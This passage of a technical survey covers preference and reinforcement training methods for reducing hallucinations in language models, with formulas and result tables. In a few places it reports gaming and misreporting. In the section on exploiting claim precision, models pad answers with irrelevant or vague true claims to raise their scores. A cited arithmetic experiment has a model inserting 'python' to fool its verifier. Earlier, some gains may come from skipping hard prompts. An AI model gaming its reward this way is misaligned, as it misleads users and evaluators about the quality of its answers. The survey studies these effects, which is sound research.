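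Even pairs built from a policy's own answers go out of date in offline training, because they show the mistakes the policy made before training started. After some updates, it may make different ones. To address this, Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, trained in three rounds and collected new prompts, answers and fact checks before each. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters reached an F1@100 of 77.1 after one round and 86.5 after three. The later rounds also added data, which may account for part of the gain. But extra passes over the same data made the model worse, so longer training alone doesn't explain the gain.

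### Errors inside the winning answer

Suppose a fact-checker compares two four-sentence biographies of Marie Curie. The preferred biography has three correct sentences and one that wrongly says she was born in Kraków. The rejected one has one correct sentence and three false ones. The ranking is right, but an answer's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its sentences, so DPO also pushes up the probability of the Kraków sentence and pushes down the probability of the rejected biography's correct sentence.

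Mask-DPO leaves those two sentences out of the loss. A model trained to detect hallucinations marks each sentence as correct or false. If $C_w$ is the set of correct sentences in the winner and $F_l$ the set of false sentences in the loser, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{i \in C_w} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})} \;-\; \beta \sum_{j \in F_l} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_j \mid x, s_{<j})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_j \mid x, s_{<j})}\Big)$$

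where $s_{<i}$ stands for the sentences before $s_i$. Six of the eight sentences about Curie count. The sentence about Kraków remains in the text that the policy reads before the next sentence, but the loss no longer directly rewards writing it.

On 177 questions about topics absent from the training data, 68.4% of sentences were correct with ordinary DPO and 77.5% with the mask. However, the detector that graded these answers had also labeled the training data. When Gu and colleagues graded the answers with FActScore instead, the mask raised the score only from 23.4% to 25.6%.

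Mask-DPO also improved accuracy on biographies, which the model had not trained on, raising its FActScore from 30.29% to 39.39%. FactTune, applied to the same starting model, raised it to 37.97%, so most of the improvement came without the mask. Spreading the same number of training questions over more topics also helped. One question on each of 2,682 topics gave 69.0% correct sentences on the 177 test questions, compared with 65.0% for three questions on each of 894 topics.

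FactAlign also labels sentences, but uses KTO. DPO would need two alternative sentences that follow the same text, whereas KTO can train on each sentence of an existing answer, given the text before it. Huang and Chen label a sentence desirable only if Wikipedia supports every claim in it. They also label the whole answer desirable if its F1@100 exceeds 0.75, and add the two losses, giving the sentence loss twice the weight. With one round of training, leaving out the sentence labels lowered claim precision from 78.4% to 73.3% and F1@100 from 77.1 to 73.1.

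### Marking errors instead of choosing a winner

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, compared human labels on individual sentences with preferences between whole answers, using the same group of workers for both. The workers saw questions, reference passages and answers from a small model. In one task, they marked irrelevant phrases, sentences with wrong or unverifiable facts, and missing information. In the other, they ranked four answers to each question by comparing them two at a time.

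Each task took about six minutes per question and cost $1.65. The workers agreed with one another more when marking errors, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the more concrete definitions.

They then trained a reward model for each kind of error and gave the policy a reward at the end of each phrase, sentence or answer. One of their examples is an answer about boiling water on a mountain. The sentence stating that water takes longer to boil there gets −0.5 for factuality, and the next sentence, which correctly states that it boils at a lower temperature, gets +0.5. A preference reward instead gives the whole answer a single score of −0.35.

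The policy trained on marked errors did better than the one trained on preferences in all three error categories, in both human and automatic evaluations. But the two methods differed in several ways, including what the workers judged, how many reward models there were and where in the text the rewards were applied. A separate experiment on toxic language changed only where the reward was applied, using the same toxicity classifier to score either the whole text or each new sentence. GPT-2's toxicity score fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with whole-text rewards and to 0.081 with sentence rewards.

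*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination (RLFH), which trains a model online and has it check its own answers. The model splits each new answer into claims, looks them up in Wikipedia, and labels each one correct, hedged correct, vague, hedged wrong or wrong. It also rates how informative each claim is from 1 to 5. The reward for a claim depends on its label and rating, and is applied at the claim's last word. A further reward for informative sentences discourages very short answers.

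Using the same judgments, Wen and colleagues gave the reward at three levels of detail. The scores are FActScores averaged over two sets of questions and one of biographies:

| Where the reward falls | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| End of the answer | 0.651 | 0.647 |
| End of each sentence | 0.655 | 0.669 |
| End of each claim | 0.668 | 0.686 |

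Finer rewards gave both models higher scores, but FActScore ignores prompts that a model declines to answer. Qwen originally wrote a biography for 73% of the people in the test. That share fell to 65% with rewards for whole answers and 59% with rewards for each claim. Some of its gain on biographies may therefore come from skipping people it knew little about. Refusals explain less of its gain on HotpotQA, the source of the training questions, where its answer rate stayed between 90% and 93% and its score rose only from 0.634 to 0.651. A DPO baseline modeled on FactTune averaged 0.645 with the Llama model, but it differed from RLFH in more than the level of detail.

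### How the ranking changes length

Claim precision rewards leaving out doubtful details, while F1@100 rewards length. Under FactAlign's threshold of 0.75, an answer with 50 claims, all true, counts as undesirable because its F1 is 0.67. An answer with 125 claims, 25 of them false, has an F1 of 0.89 and counts as desirable.

Models trained with these labels changed accordingly. The first four rows of the table below cover biographies, and the last covers prompts that ask for as much detail as possible. The FactAlign figures are approximate, calculated from the average number of claims and the claim precision.

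| Method and starting model | True claims per answer | False claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| FactTune, Llama-2-7B after imitation | 13.5 → 19.3 | 6.5 → 2.8 |
| FactTune, Llama-2-Chat | 21.4 → 20.0 | 6.3 → 4.4 |
| Mask-DPO, Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 → 12.2 | 31.6 → 15.2 |
| RLFH, Qwen2.5-7B | 20.9 → 17.5 | 23.1 → 15.5 |
| FactAlign, Gemma-2B | 52 → 108 | 15 → 28 |

Claim precision rose in every row, but the numbers of true and false claims changed in quite different ways. Mask-DPO cut false claims by half and true ones by more than a quarter. FactAlign's Gemma model made twice as many true claims and nearly twice as many false ones, so precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. Only the first row shows more true claims and fewer false ones, which a change in answer length alone could not produce.

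With the larger Llama-3-8B, FactAlign increased true claims from about 87 to 104 and reduced false ones from about 34 to 29. Amatya and colleagues reproduced a gain when they tested the Gemma model that Huang and Chen released, but not when they trained their own.

Developers can choose the balance between accuracy and detail to some extent. Huang and Chen labeled some answers by precision and others by recall, and found that changing the mix shifted the model's answers along a range from short and accurate to long and detailed.

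### Correcting human preferences with truth labels

Factuality-aware Direct Preference Optimization (F-DPO) combines general preferences and factuality in the same answer pairs, whereas FLAME uses separate pairs for each and FactTune doesn't use general preferences. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) start with ordinary preference pairs and give each answer a binary label $h$, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination. The difference between the labels in a pair is $\Delta h = h_l - h_w$, where $w$ marks the preferred answer and $l$ the rejected one.

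If $\Delta h$ is −1, the preferred answer is false and the other is true, so F-DPO swaps them. It then trains with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big), \qquad m = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here $m$ measures how far the policy has moved towards the winner since training began, and $\lambda$ is the size of the margin. When both answers are true or both are false, $\Delta h$ is zero and the loss is the same as the ordinary DPO loss.

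If raters preferred the confident but wrong "1912" to the hedged but correct "1911" as the year of Curie's second Nobel Prize, DPO would make "1912" more likely. F-DPO swaps the answers, so "1911" becomes the preferred answer and $\Delta h$ becomes 1. Chaduvula and colleagues set λ to 100. With an illustrative β of 0.1, the initial loss, when $m$ is zero, is $-\log \sigma(-10)$, or about 10, compared with 0.69 for ordinary DPO. The gradient weight is almost 1 instead of 0.5.

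The weight would return to 0.5 only if $m$ reached 100, which would mean that the odds of the true answer over the false one had grown by a factor of $e^{100}$. In practice, such a pair keeps nearly its full weight throughout training. Results changed little for λ between 50 and 100 because the starting weight is already 0.993 at λ = 50. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO could degenerate without a weight that shrinks as the policy learns. Chaduvula and colleagues saw no sign of this degeneration, and helpfulness scores on held-out prompts rose for all seven models they trained.

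The largest improvement was for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer's factuality from 0 to 10, and the hallucination rate is the share of answers scoring below 5:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.424 |
| DPO | 0.302 |
| DPO with swapped pairs | 0.280 |
| Margin without swapping | 0.150 |
| F-DPO (margin and swapping) | 0.084 |

The margin produced most of the improvement, and it also does part of the job of swapping. If a false answer remains the winner, $\Delta h$ is −1 and the loss becomes $-\log \sigma(\beta(m + 100))$, which is close to zero. The margin therefore removes nearly all the influence of misordered pairs, while swapping makes them useful for training.

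Compared with the untrained model, ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven cases. F-DPO lowered it in six, but raised it from 0.098 to 0.116 for Gemma-2-2B.

### Whether planted errors make the task easier

Many of the false answers in F-DPO's training data are artificial. Chaduvula and colleagues had a language model rewrite correct answers to include two or three factual errors while keeping them fluent and confident. After mixing these with real answers, they had 45,000 pairs. In 20,000 of them, the preferred answer was factual and the rejected answer was hallucinated.

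When the two answers differ only by a planted error, they have similar length and style, so the policy can't lower the loss just by becoming terser or plainer. But another model wrote the errors, so the policy may never have been likely to make them, and learning to avoid them may do little to reduce its own mistakes. Razin and colleagues also found that DPO can make the winner less likely when the two texts are nearly identical, as they are here. The planted errors probably make the training task easier than the real one, but none of the paper's ablations tests this by removing them.

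Results on other tests are mixed. F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%. The test used a multiple-choice format in which the model has to give a true statement a higher probability than false ones, much as in training. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate rose from 0.017 to 0.030.

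With the same judge, the untrained Qwen3-8B had a hallucination rate of 42.4% on the first set of prompts and 1.7% on AlpacaEval. Its answers to the first set were also generally poor, with 49.2% rated inadequate for helpfulness, compared with 4.0% on AlpacaEval. Some of the fall in hallucination rate from 42.4% to 8.4% may therefore reflect better answers overall, not just fewer false statements.

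When asked to score factuality, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave 1 out of 10 to an answer that complied with a request to break into encrypted systems, because it was "illegal and unethical", and 9 to a refusal. GPT-4o-mini had also labeled the training data, with instructions to mark vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated. However, its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings on a sample of answers.

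F-DPO's data also include 10,000 pairs in which both answers are hallucinated. Truth labels can't order these pairs, so they keep their original order, which is based on general preference. Removing them raised the hallucination rate for three of the five models tested (from 0.008 to 0.024 for Qwen2.5-14B) and lowered it for the other two (from 0.082 to 0.062 for Qwen2-7B). Because the pairs weren't ranked by accuracy, this test doesn't show what would happen if the less inaccurate answer were always preferred.

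## Ranking one wrong answer above another

A binary truth label gives two false answers the same mark, so it can't rank one above the other. Ranking them by accuracy makes sense only if one falsehood can be closer to the truth than another. For example, the solar system has eight planets, and "nine" is intuitively a smaller mistake than "nine billion". But philosophers have struggled to define closeness to the truth in general, and one of their difficulties also affects the scoring of long answers.

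### Closeness to the truth

Philosophers call closeness to the truth "truthlikeness". The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought that even good scientific theories are probably false, so he needed the idea to explain how science makes progress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) sets out his definition, which compares everything that follows logically from two theories. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences and more, without any extra false ones, or if A has all of B's true consequences but only some of its false ones.

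In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other. Suppose A and B are both false, and let $f$ be a false consequence of A.

- If A has a true consequence $t$ that B lacks, A also implies "$t$ and $f$". That statement is false, and B doesn't imply it, so A has an extra false consequence.
- If B has a false consequence $g$ that A lacks, B also implies "if $f$ then $g$". Logic counts that statement as true because $f$ is false. A can't imply it, because together with $f$ it would give $g$. So A lacks one of B's true consequences.

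Tichý proposed counting errors about basic facts instead. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of "cold, rainy and windy" makes one error, "cold, dry and windy" makes two, and "cold, dry and still" makes three.

Miller objected that the count depends on the language. Call weather "Minnesotan" if it is hot exactly when it is rainy, and "Arizonan" if it is hot exactly when it is windy. The actual weather is then hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan, and the same forecasts come out in the opposite order:

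| Forecast | Errors | The same forecast in Miller's terms | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

One reply is that "rainy" names a real feature and "Minnesotan" doesn't. Logic alone can't settle this, because we can just as well define "rainy" as "hot exactly when Minnesotan".

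Claim precision has a milder version of Miller's problem, because it depends on how the checker divides a text into claims. For example, one answer might say "Marie Curie was born in Kraków in November 1867" and another "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She won her second Nobel Prize in 1935." The second answer has one true claim out of two, so it scores 0.5. The first ranks below it with a score of 0 if the checker treats it as a single claim, but above it with 0.67 if the checker separates the place, month and year. Two studies that extract claims differently could therefore train on opposite rankings of the same pair.

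### Training on wrong answers only

Yao and colleagues tested whether a model can learn from pairs in which both answers are wrong. They chose four tasks for which they could roughly measure how good a wrong answer was:

- In Knowledge Crosswords, the model fills three blanks with names that fit a set of facts. The measure is the share of blanks it fills correctly.
- In a shortest-path task, the model looks for the shortest route through a network. The measure falls from 1 for the shortest route to 0 for the longest. If those have lengths 5 and 15, a route of length 8 scores 0.7 and one of length 11 scores 0.4.
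- For biographies, the measure is FActScore, and a biography counts as correct if it scores above 0.9.
- In COM², a multiple-choice test of common sense, a separate model rates how plausible each option is.

Because the researchers wanted to imitate problems with no known answer, they mostly ranked the training pairs without these measures. They tried five methods:

1. Prefer the longer answer.
2. Prefer the answer that the model gives more often when asked repeatedly.
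3. Prefer the answer to which the model assigns a higher probability.
4. Ask a model to compare the two answers, then ask again with the order swapped, and keep only consistent verdicts.
5. Ask a model to score each answer from 0 to 5, and keep only the pairs with the widest gaps.

Preferring the longer answer did slightly worse than chance. The best method was to have GPT-4o score the answers, which ordered 70.9% of pairs correctly among the 10% with the widest score gaps and 64.1% among the widest 50%. Across all pairs, it ordered only 39.3% correctly, partly because GPT-4o often gave both answers the same score and ties counted as errors. GPT-4o was also worse at judging its own mistakes. Among the 10% of biography pairs with the widest score gaps, it ordered 79.5% of Llama-3-8B's pairs correctly but only 58.6% of its own.

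Yao and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 4,000 wrong-only pairs at a time. The answers came either from Llama alone or from a mix of Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The rankings came from GPT-4o's comparisons, from its scores with the 50% or the 10% filter, or from the measure of wrongness itself. That made eight runs per task, and the table shows their averages:

| Task | Score of wrong answers | Accuracy |
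|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Crosswords | 0.466 → 0.523 | 55.5% → 58.7% |
| Shortest path | 0.750 → 0.829 | 14.2% → 22.5% |
| Biographies | 0.532 → 0.667 | 2.7% → 8.0% |
| COM² | 0.312 → 0.337 | 66.9% → 68.3% |

Accuracy rose by 4.5 points on average, although the training data contained no correct answers. Calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, fell by 4.4 points. The test sets had only about 62 questions per task (38 for shortest paths), so the gain on COM² may be noise. Nearly every biography counts as wrong at a threshold of 0.9, so the biography pairs are much like those that FactTune ranks by claim precision, which makes the biography result less surprising.

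The benefit didn't extend far beyond the training tasks. On two related tasks outside the model's training, wrong answers improved by 0.118 on the measures used, but accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. When Yao and colleagues trained on medical exam questions, all four runs ended slightly below the original accuracy of 56.6%. On college science problems, three of the four runs also ended slightly below the original accuracy for that task.

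They also compared wrong-only pairs with ordinary pairs of a right and a wrong answer, leaving out biographies. Right-over-wrong pairs raised accuracy most, by an average of 13.4 points, compared with about 7 for the wrong-only setups they selected as best for each task. An equal mixture of the two kinds reduced calibration error most, by 10.7 points.

The results differed greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. On Knowledge Crosswords, where Llama was already right more than half the time, right-over-wrong pairs raised accuracy to 80.5%, while wrong-only pairs never raised it above 62.7%. On shortest paths, where Llama started at 14.2%, wrong-only pairs did better, reaching 30.3% against 26.8% for right-over-wrong pairs. The gap was wider when all the answers came from Llama, with wrong-only pairs reaching 29.2% and right-over-wrong pairs 15.3%. Wrong-only pairs seem most useful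 when the model rarely finds the right answer.

### Why a better judge barely helped

Yao and colleagues found only a weak link between how accurately the judge ranked answers and how much less wrong the trained model's answers became, and no significant link with gains in the model's accuracy or calibration. Ranking pairs by the measure itself, which by definition makes no errors, raised accuracy by 4.1 points with Llama's answers and 4.9 with mixed answers. Ranking them by GPT-4o's scores with the 10% filter raised it more, by 6.0 and 7.0 points.

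Part of the explanation is that random mistakes cancel out. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty verifiers, mostly in online training, and concludes that random errors mainly slow learning. In one of those studies, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. A Llama model, however, collapsed when 30% were flipped.

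The 10% filter also keeps pairs whose answers seem far apart in quality, whereas error-free rankings include pairs that barely differ. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested the effect of this gap with 21 datasets, each pairing answers from a larger and a smaller Qwen model. Gains grew with the gap until it reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale. The accuracy of individual labels mattered less. Training on labels that always preferred the larger model's answer gave an average score of 63.4 on 11 tests, compared with 62.9 for training on GPT-4o's judgments of the same pairs.

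Some of the gain may not depend on the order at all. DPO can lower the probability of both answers in a pair, and *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that the lost probability may go to other answers, especially ones that were already likely. Razin and colleagues note that this is nearly always harmful when few answers are correct and the preferred answer is one of them. But if both answers in the pair are wrong, this shift could make the correct answer more likely. Every method that Yao and colleagues used to rank training pairs did better than chance overall, so their runs don't show what effect randomly ordered pairs would have had.

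Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller Llama, and its average score on eight tests rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the preferences, the score fell to 63.2 instead. The order therefore mattered, though the differences are small.

A simpler experiment shows how DPO can take a model beyond both answers in a pair. A model that normally wrote 5.9 bold headings per answer wrote 81.1 after it was trained to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two. With the preference reversed, it wrote 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it wrote 6.1. Training pushed the model in the direction of the difference, even though both examples had fewer headings than it normally wrote. A model that learns from "less wrong" pairs might reach correct answers in the same way. However, learning a general direction can't give a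 model a fact it lacks. In Geng and colleagues' best run on pairs of weak answers, an 8-billion-parameter model's score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, rose only from 29.6 to 31.7.

The experiments by Yao and colleagues are therefore better evidence that wrong-only pairs can help than that models learn fine degrees of wrongness from them. The exception is the biography task, where more accurate rankings brought clearly larger gains, so the model probably learned from the differences in accuracy.

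### Whether near misses teach plausible falsehoods

Rewarding near misses could make a model's errors harder to notice. Anyone who knows that Marie Curie died in 1934 will reject 1935 as the year of her second Nobel Prize, but 1912 looks plausible. A common reply is that rewarding near misses matters only when the model never produces the correct answer, because otherwise the correct answer gets a higher reward and training favors it.

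The reply is right only if the reward for a near miss is small enough. Suppose the reference model answers 1911 (correct) 1% of the time, 1912 20% of the time, and something further off 79% of the time. With β = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for the correct year, the ideal policy depends on what 1912 earns:

| Reward for 1912 | Probability of 1911 | Probability of 1912 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% | 0.1% |
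| 0.2 | 99.0% | 0.7% |
| 0.8 | 27.0% | 73.0% |

With a reward of 0.8 for the near miss, 1912, the policy gives that answer more often than the correct one, 1911. It can produce the correct answer, but the reference model gives the near miss 20 times as often. If the reference model never answered 1911, a reward of either 0.2 or 0.8 would mainly replace larger errors with 1912, which is closer to the truth but still false.

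Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, observed a similar problem in GRPO, which reinforces any answer that beats its group's average. They trained a model to judge which of two solutions to a problem was correct. Rewards ranged from −2 to 1, and anything below zero counted as a failure. In one case, a failed judgment earned −1, but its group averaged −1.125, so its advantage was +0.125. In an early batch, 18% of answers were failures that GRPO reinforced.

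One remedy is to treat a group average below zero as zero, which gives every failure a negative advantage. The effects were small. With this change, a model trained on coding problems scored 65.5% on coding instead of 67.1%, but 61.7% on mathematics instead of 60.2%. For a model trained on mathematics, the change lowered the mathematics score from 63.0% to 61.5% and raised the coding score from 47.0% to 47.2%. Reinforcing failures may make a model's skills transfer slightly less well, but it didn't hurt performance on the training task.

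Ranking failures can help considerably on hard problems. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes a model that writes programs to solve planning problems, such as assigning ships to berths. A correct result earns 1. A program that runs but gives the wrong result earns 0, one with no feasible solution earns −0.1, and one with a syntax error earns −0.15. Unlike a binary reward, these tiers still give better failures a higher reward when every attempt in a group fails. On 93 hard problems, accuracy on the first attempt was 25.5% with a binary reward and 34.4% with the tiers.

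The rewards for different kinds of failure differ much less from each other than from the reward for a correct result, so a near miss is unlikely to crowd out a correct answer. However, the tiers rank only kinds of failure, so a result off by 1% earns the same as one off by 500%. The experiment shows that ranking failures is useful, but not that they should be ranked by closeness to the truth. In a separate run, the researchers gave every answer in an all-failed group a negative advantage, much as Garg and colleagues did. The best validation score was 47.2%, compared with 50.0% for ordinary GRPO, though even the starting scores of identical models varied by about six points.

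Neither experiment used factual questions or measured whether people found the remaining errors harder to spot. For factual questions, it matters a lot whether the judge ranks answers by how close they are to the truth or only by how plausible they sound, because a judge's consistent errors don't cancel out as random ones do. Gupta and Joshi report an arithmetic experiment in which the verifier wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to use the word, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. A bias towards plausible falsehoods would be harder to detect, especially on the problems for which Yao and colleagues proposed wrong-only training, because nobody has correct answers to check the judge against.

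## All-or-nothing reward versus partial credit

If a biography has nine true claims and one false one, an all-or-nothing reward gives it 0, while partial credit can give it 0.9. Developers have trained models online with both kinds of reward. Chen and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They found that their all-or-nothing method, Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR), left fewer false claims than partial credit and did less harm to the model's other abilities.

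### How Binary RAR scores an answer

The training prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, from which GPT-4.1 selected those containing checkable facts. For each prompt, Chen and colleagues searched Google using the chatbot's original answer and stored up to ten of the web pages they found. They dropped prompts with fewer than three pages. Training then repeats these steps:

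1. The policy writes eight answers to a prompt.
2. For each answer, a keyword search selects the eight most relevant passages from the stored pages.
3. A verifier, the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B, reads the prompt, the whole answer and the passages, and looks for contradictions.
4. The answer earns 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. GRPO then updates the policy.

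This test is strict about errors but doesn't require evidence for every claim. An answer isn't penalized for leaving facts out, "I don't know" earns 1, and a claim passes if the passages neither support nor contradict it. Suppose a biography of Marie Curie invents a childhood friend whom no web page mentions. VeriScore would count the claim as unsupported, but Binary RAR would let it pass. Binary RAR also doesn't penalize a true claim that the search missed. It was two to four times faster than VeriScore, because the verifier reads each answer once instead of checking its claims separately.

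### What each reward does to error-free answers

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that the ideal policy $\pi^{*}$ under a KL penalty is the reference model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The proof starts from the same expression for the reward as the derivation of DPO:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

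Averaging this over the answers of any policy $\pi$ and subtracting the KL penalty cancels the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*})$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is zero if $\pi$ equals $\pi^{*}$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^{*}$ has the highest score.

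With a binary reward, $\exp(r/\beta)$ has only two values, $e^{1/\beta}$ for error-free answers and 1 for the rest. Two error-free answers therefore keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. Take β = 0.5 and three possible answers, two without errors and one with a single error in ten claims. The binary reward multiplies each error-free answer by $e^{2}$, or 7.39, and leaves the flawed one alone. Claim precision multiplies the flawed answer by $e^{1.8}$, or 6.05. After rescaling, the probabilities are:

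| Answer | Reference model | Binary reward | Claim precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 20% | 42% | 22% |
| No errors | 20% | 42% | 22% |
| One error in ten claims | 60% | 17% | 55% |

In the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) version of the paper, Chen and colleagues use this property to explain the results. They argue that Binary RAR preserves a model's abilities because it makes flawed answers less likely without changing the distribution of error-free ones.

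The argument is correct, but it separates the two rewards less than it first appears to. Claim precision also keeps the two error-free answers in this example equally likely, since both score 1. Their odds would change only if the reward scored them differently. VeriScore can do that in practice, because a search may confirm every claim in one true answer but only seven out of ten in another.

The gap between 17% and 55% also depends on β. Claim precision with β = 0.05 would cut the flawed answer to 17% too. With β at 0.001, which Chen and colleagues used for their larger model, the ideal policy would almost never give the flawed answer under either reward. Dymetman's formula for the binary case shows how small that value is. If the reference model is right a share $a$ of the time and the developer wants a share $\mu$, then

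$$\beta = \frac{1}{\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \log\frac{1-a}{a}}$$

Going from 10% to 90% takes a β of 0.23, and going from 50% to 90% takes 0.45. A β of 0.001 is far below both values, so the formula can't explain why one reward works better than the other there, and the explanation has to come from how training proceeds.

### When GRPO removes the difference

GRPO's normalization can make the two rewards identical. Suppose a group of answers earns only two distinct rewards, and a share $p$ of the answers earns the higher one. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives these advantages, ignoring the small constant in the denominator:

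$$A_{\mathrm{high}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\mathrm{low}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

The reward values no longer affect the advantages. In a group of five with two error-free answers and three that each have one error in ten claims, the advantages are 1.22 and −0.82 whether a flawed answer receives 0 or 0.9. GRPO would therefore treat the two rewards in the example above identically.

This holds only if the answers with the higher reward are error-free. If half the answers in a group have claim precision 0.9 and half have 0.8, the binary reward is zero for all of them, but the graded reward is still higher for the more precise half. The two rewards also differ when a group has three or more levels of precision, as it usually will for long answers.

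For an answer with only one claim, claim precision is itself 0 or 1. Partial credit should therefore matter most for long answers.

### Results on Qwen3

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, with several methods. In the table, the long-form column averages hallucination rates on biographies and on questions about other people, places and things. The short-form column averages the shares of wrong answers on two question sets. The AlpacaEval column gives the length-adjusted share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 rates the trained model's answer above a standard one.

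| Training of Qwen3-8B | Long-form hallucination | Short-form hallucination | AlpacaEval | Average of ten ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Imitating its most accurate answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO on pairs ranked by VeriScore | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| GRPO, general quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
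| GRPO, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The ICML abstract reports the same relative reductions for Binary RAR, 39.3% on long answers and 54.4% on short ones.

On long answers, Binary RAR was only 3.1 points better than VeriScore, and nearly all of that gain came from biographies (45.8% against 51.7%, where lower is better). On the other long-form test, they scored almost the same (29.2% and 29.5%). The much larger gap on short answers probably comes mainly from Binary RAR giving credit for "I don't know". When prompts required an answer, accuracy stayed about the same as before training, so the model hadn't lost that knowledge.

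The binary reward has a clearer advantage on AlpacaEval. The VeriScore model lost 12.5 points and the Binary RAR model lost 0.8, even though Chen and colleagues stopped VeriScore training at 1,000 steps to limit the damage and typically ran the other methods for 2,000. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, VeriScore lowered the AlpacaEval score by only 3.3 points, but it left 46.9% of long-form claims false, compared with 37.7% for Binary RAR.

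Binary RAR made biographies much shorter without removing much true information. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. False claims therefore dropped from about 21 per biography to about 5.

The quality judge made long answers less accurate. In one example, Chen and colleagues corrected a factual error in an answer, and the judge's score rose by only 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10.

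### How models exploit claim precision

The model trained on VeriScore learned to raise its share of supported claims, and therefore its score, without giving better answers. It added true statements that had little to do with the question and replaced specific information with general statements that were almost certain to be true.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), a separate team based mainly at Meta, reported the same behavior in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. When they asked a model who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that few details about his work were available, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. Such an answer scores well on both accuracy and detail.

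Their solution keeps partial credit but adds a check on relevance. If an answer $y$ has $T$ claims, of which $F$ are supported, its reward is

$$R(y) = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\,y \succ y_{\mathrm{ref}}\,]$$

The first term is claim precision with 1 added to the denominator. This slightly favors longer answers, since a single true claim scores 0.5 and thirty true claims out of thirty score 0.97. The second term rewards detail directly. The third adds μ if a language model judges the answer better than one from a reference model. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

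VeriScore took about two minutes to check each answer, which was too slow for online training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reduced this to under five seconds by checking claims in parallel. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate its own most accurate answers, then trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 prompts. The results below are averages over six tests. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

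| Reward | λ | μ | Claim precision | True claims | False or unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
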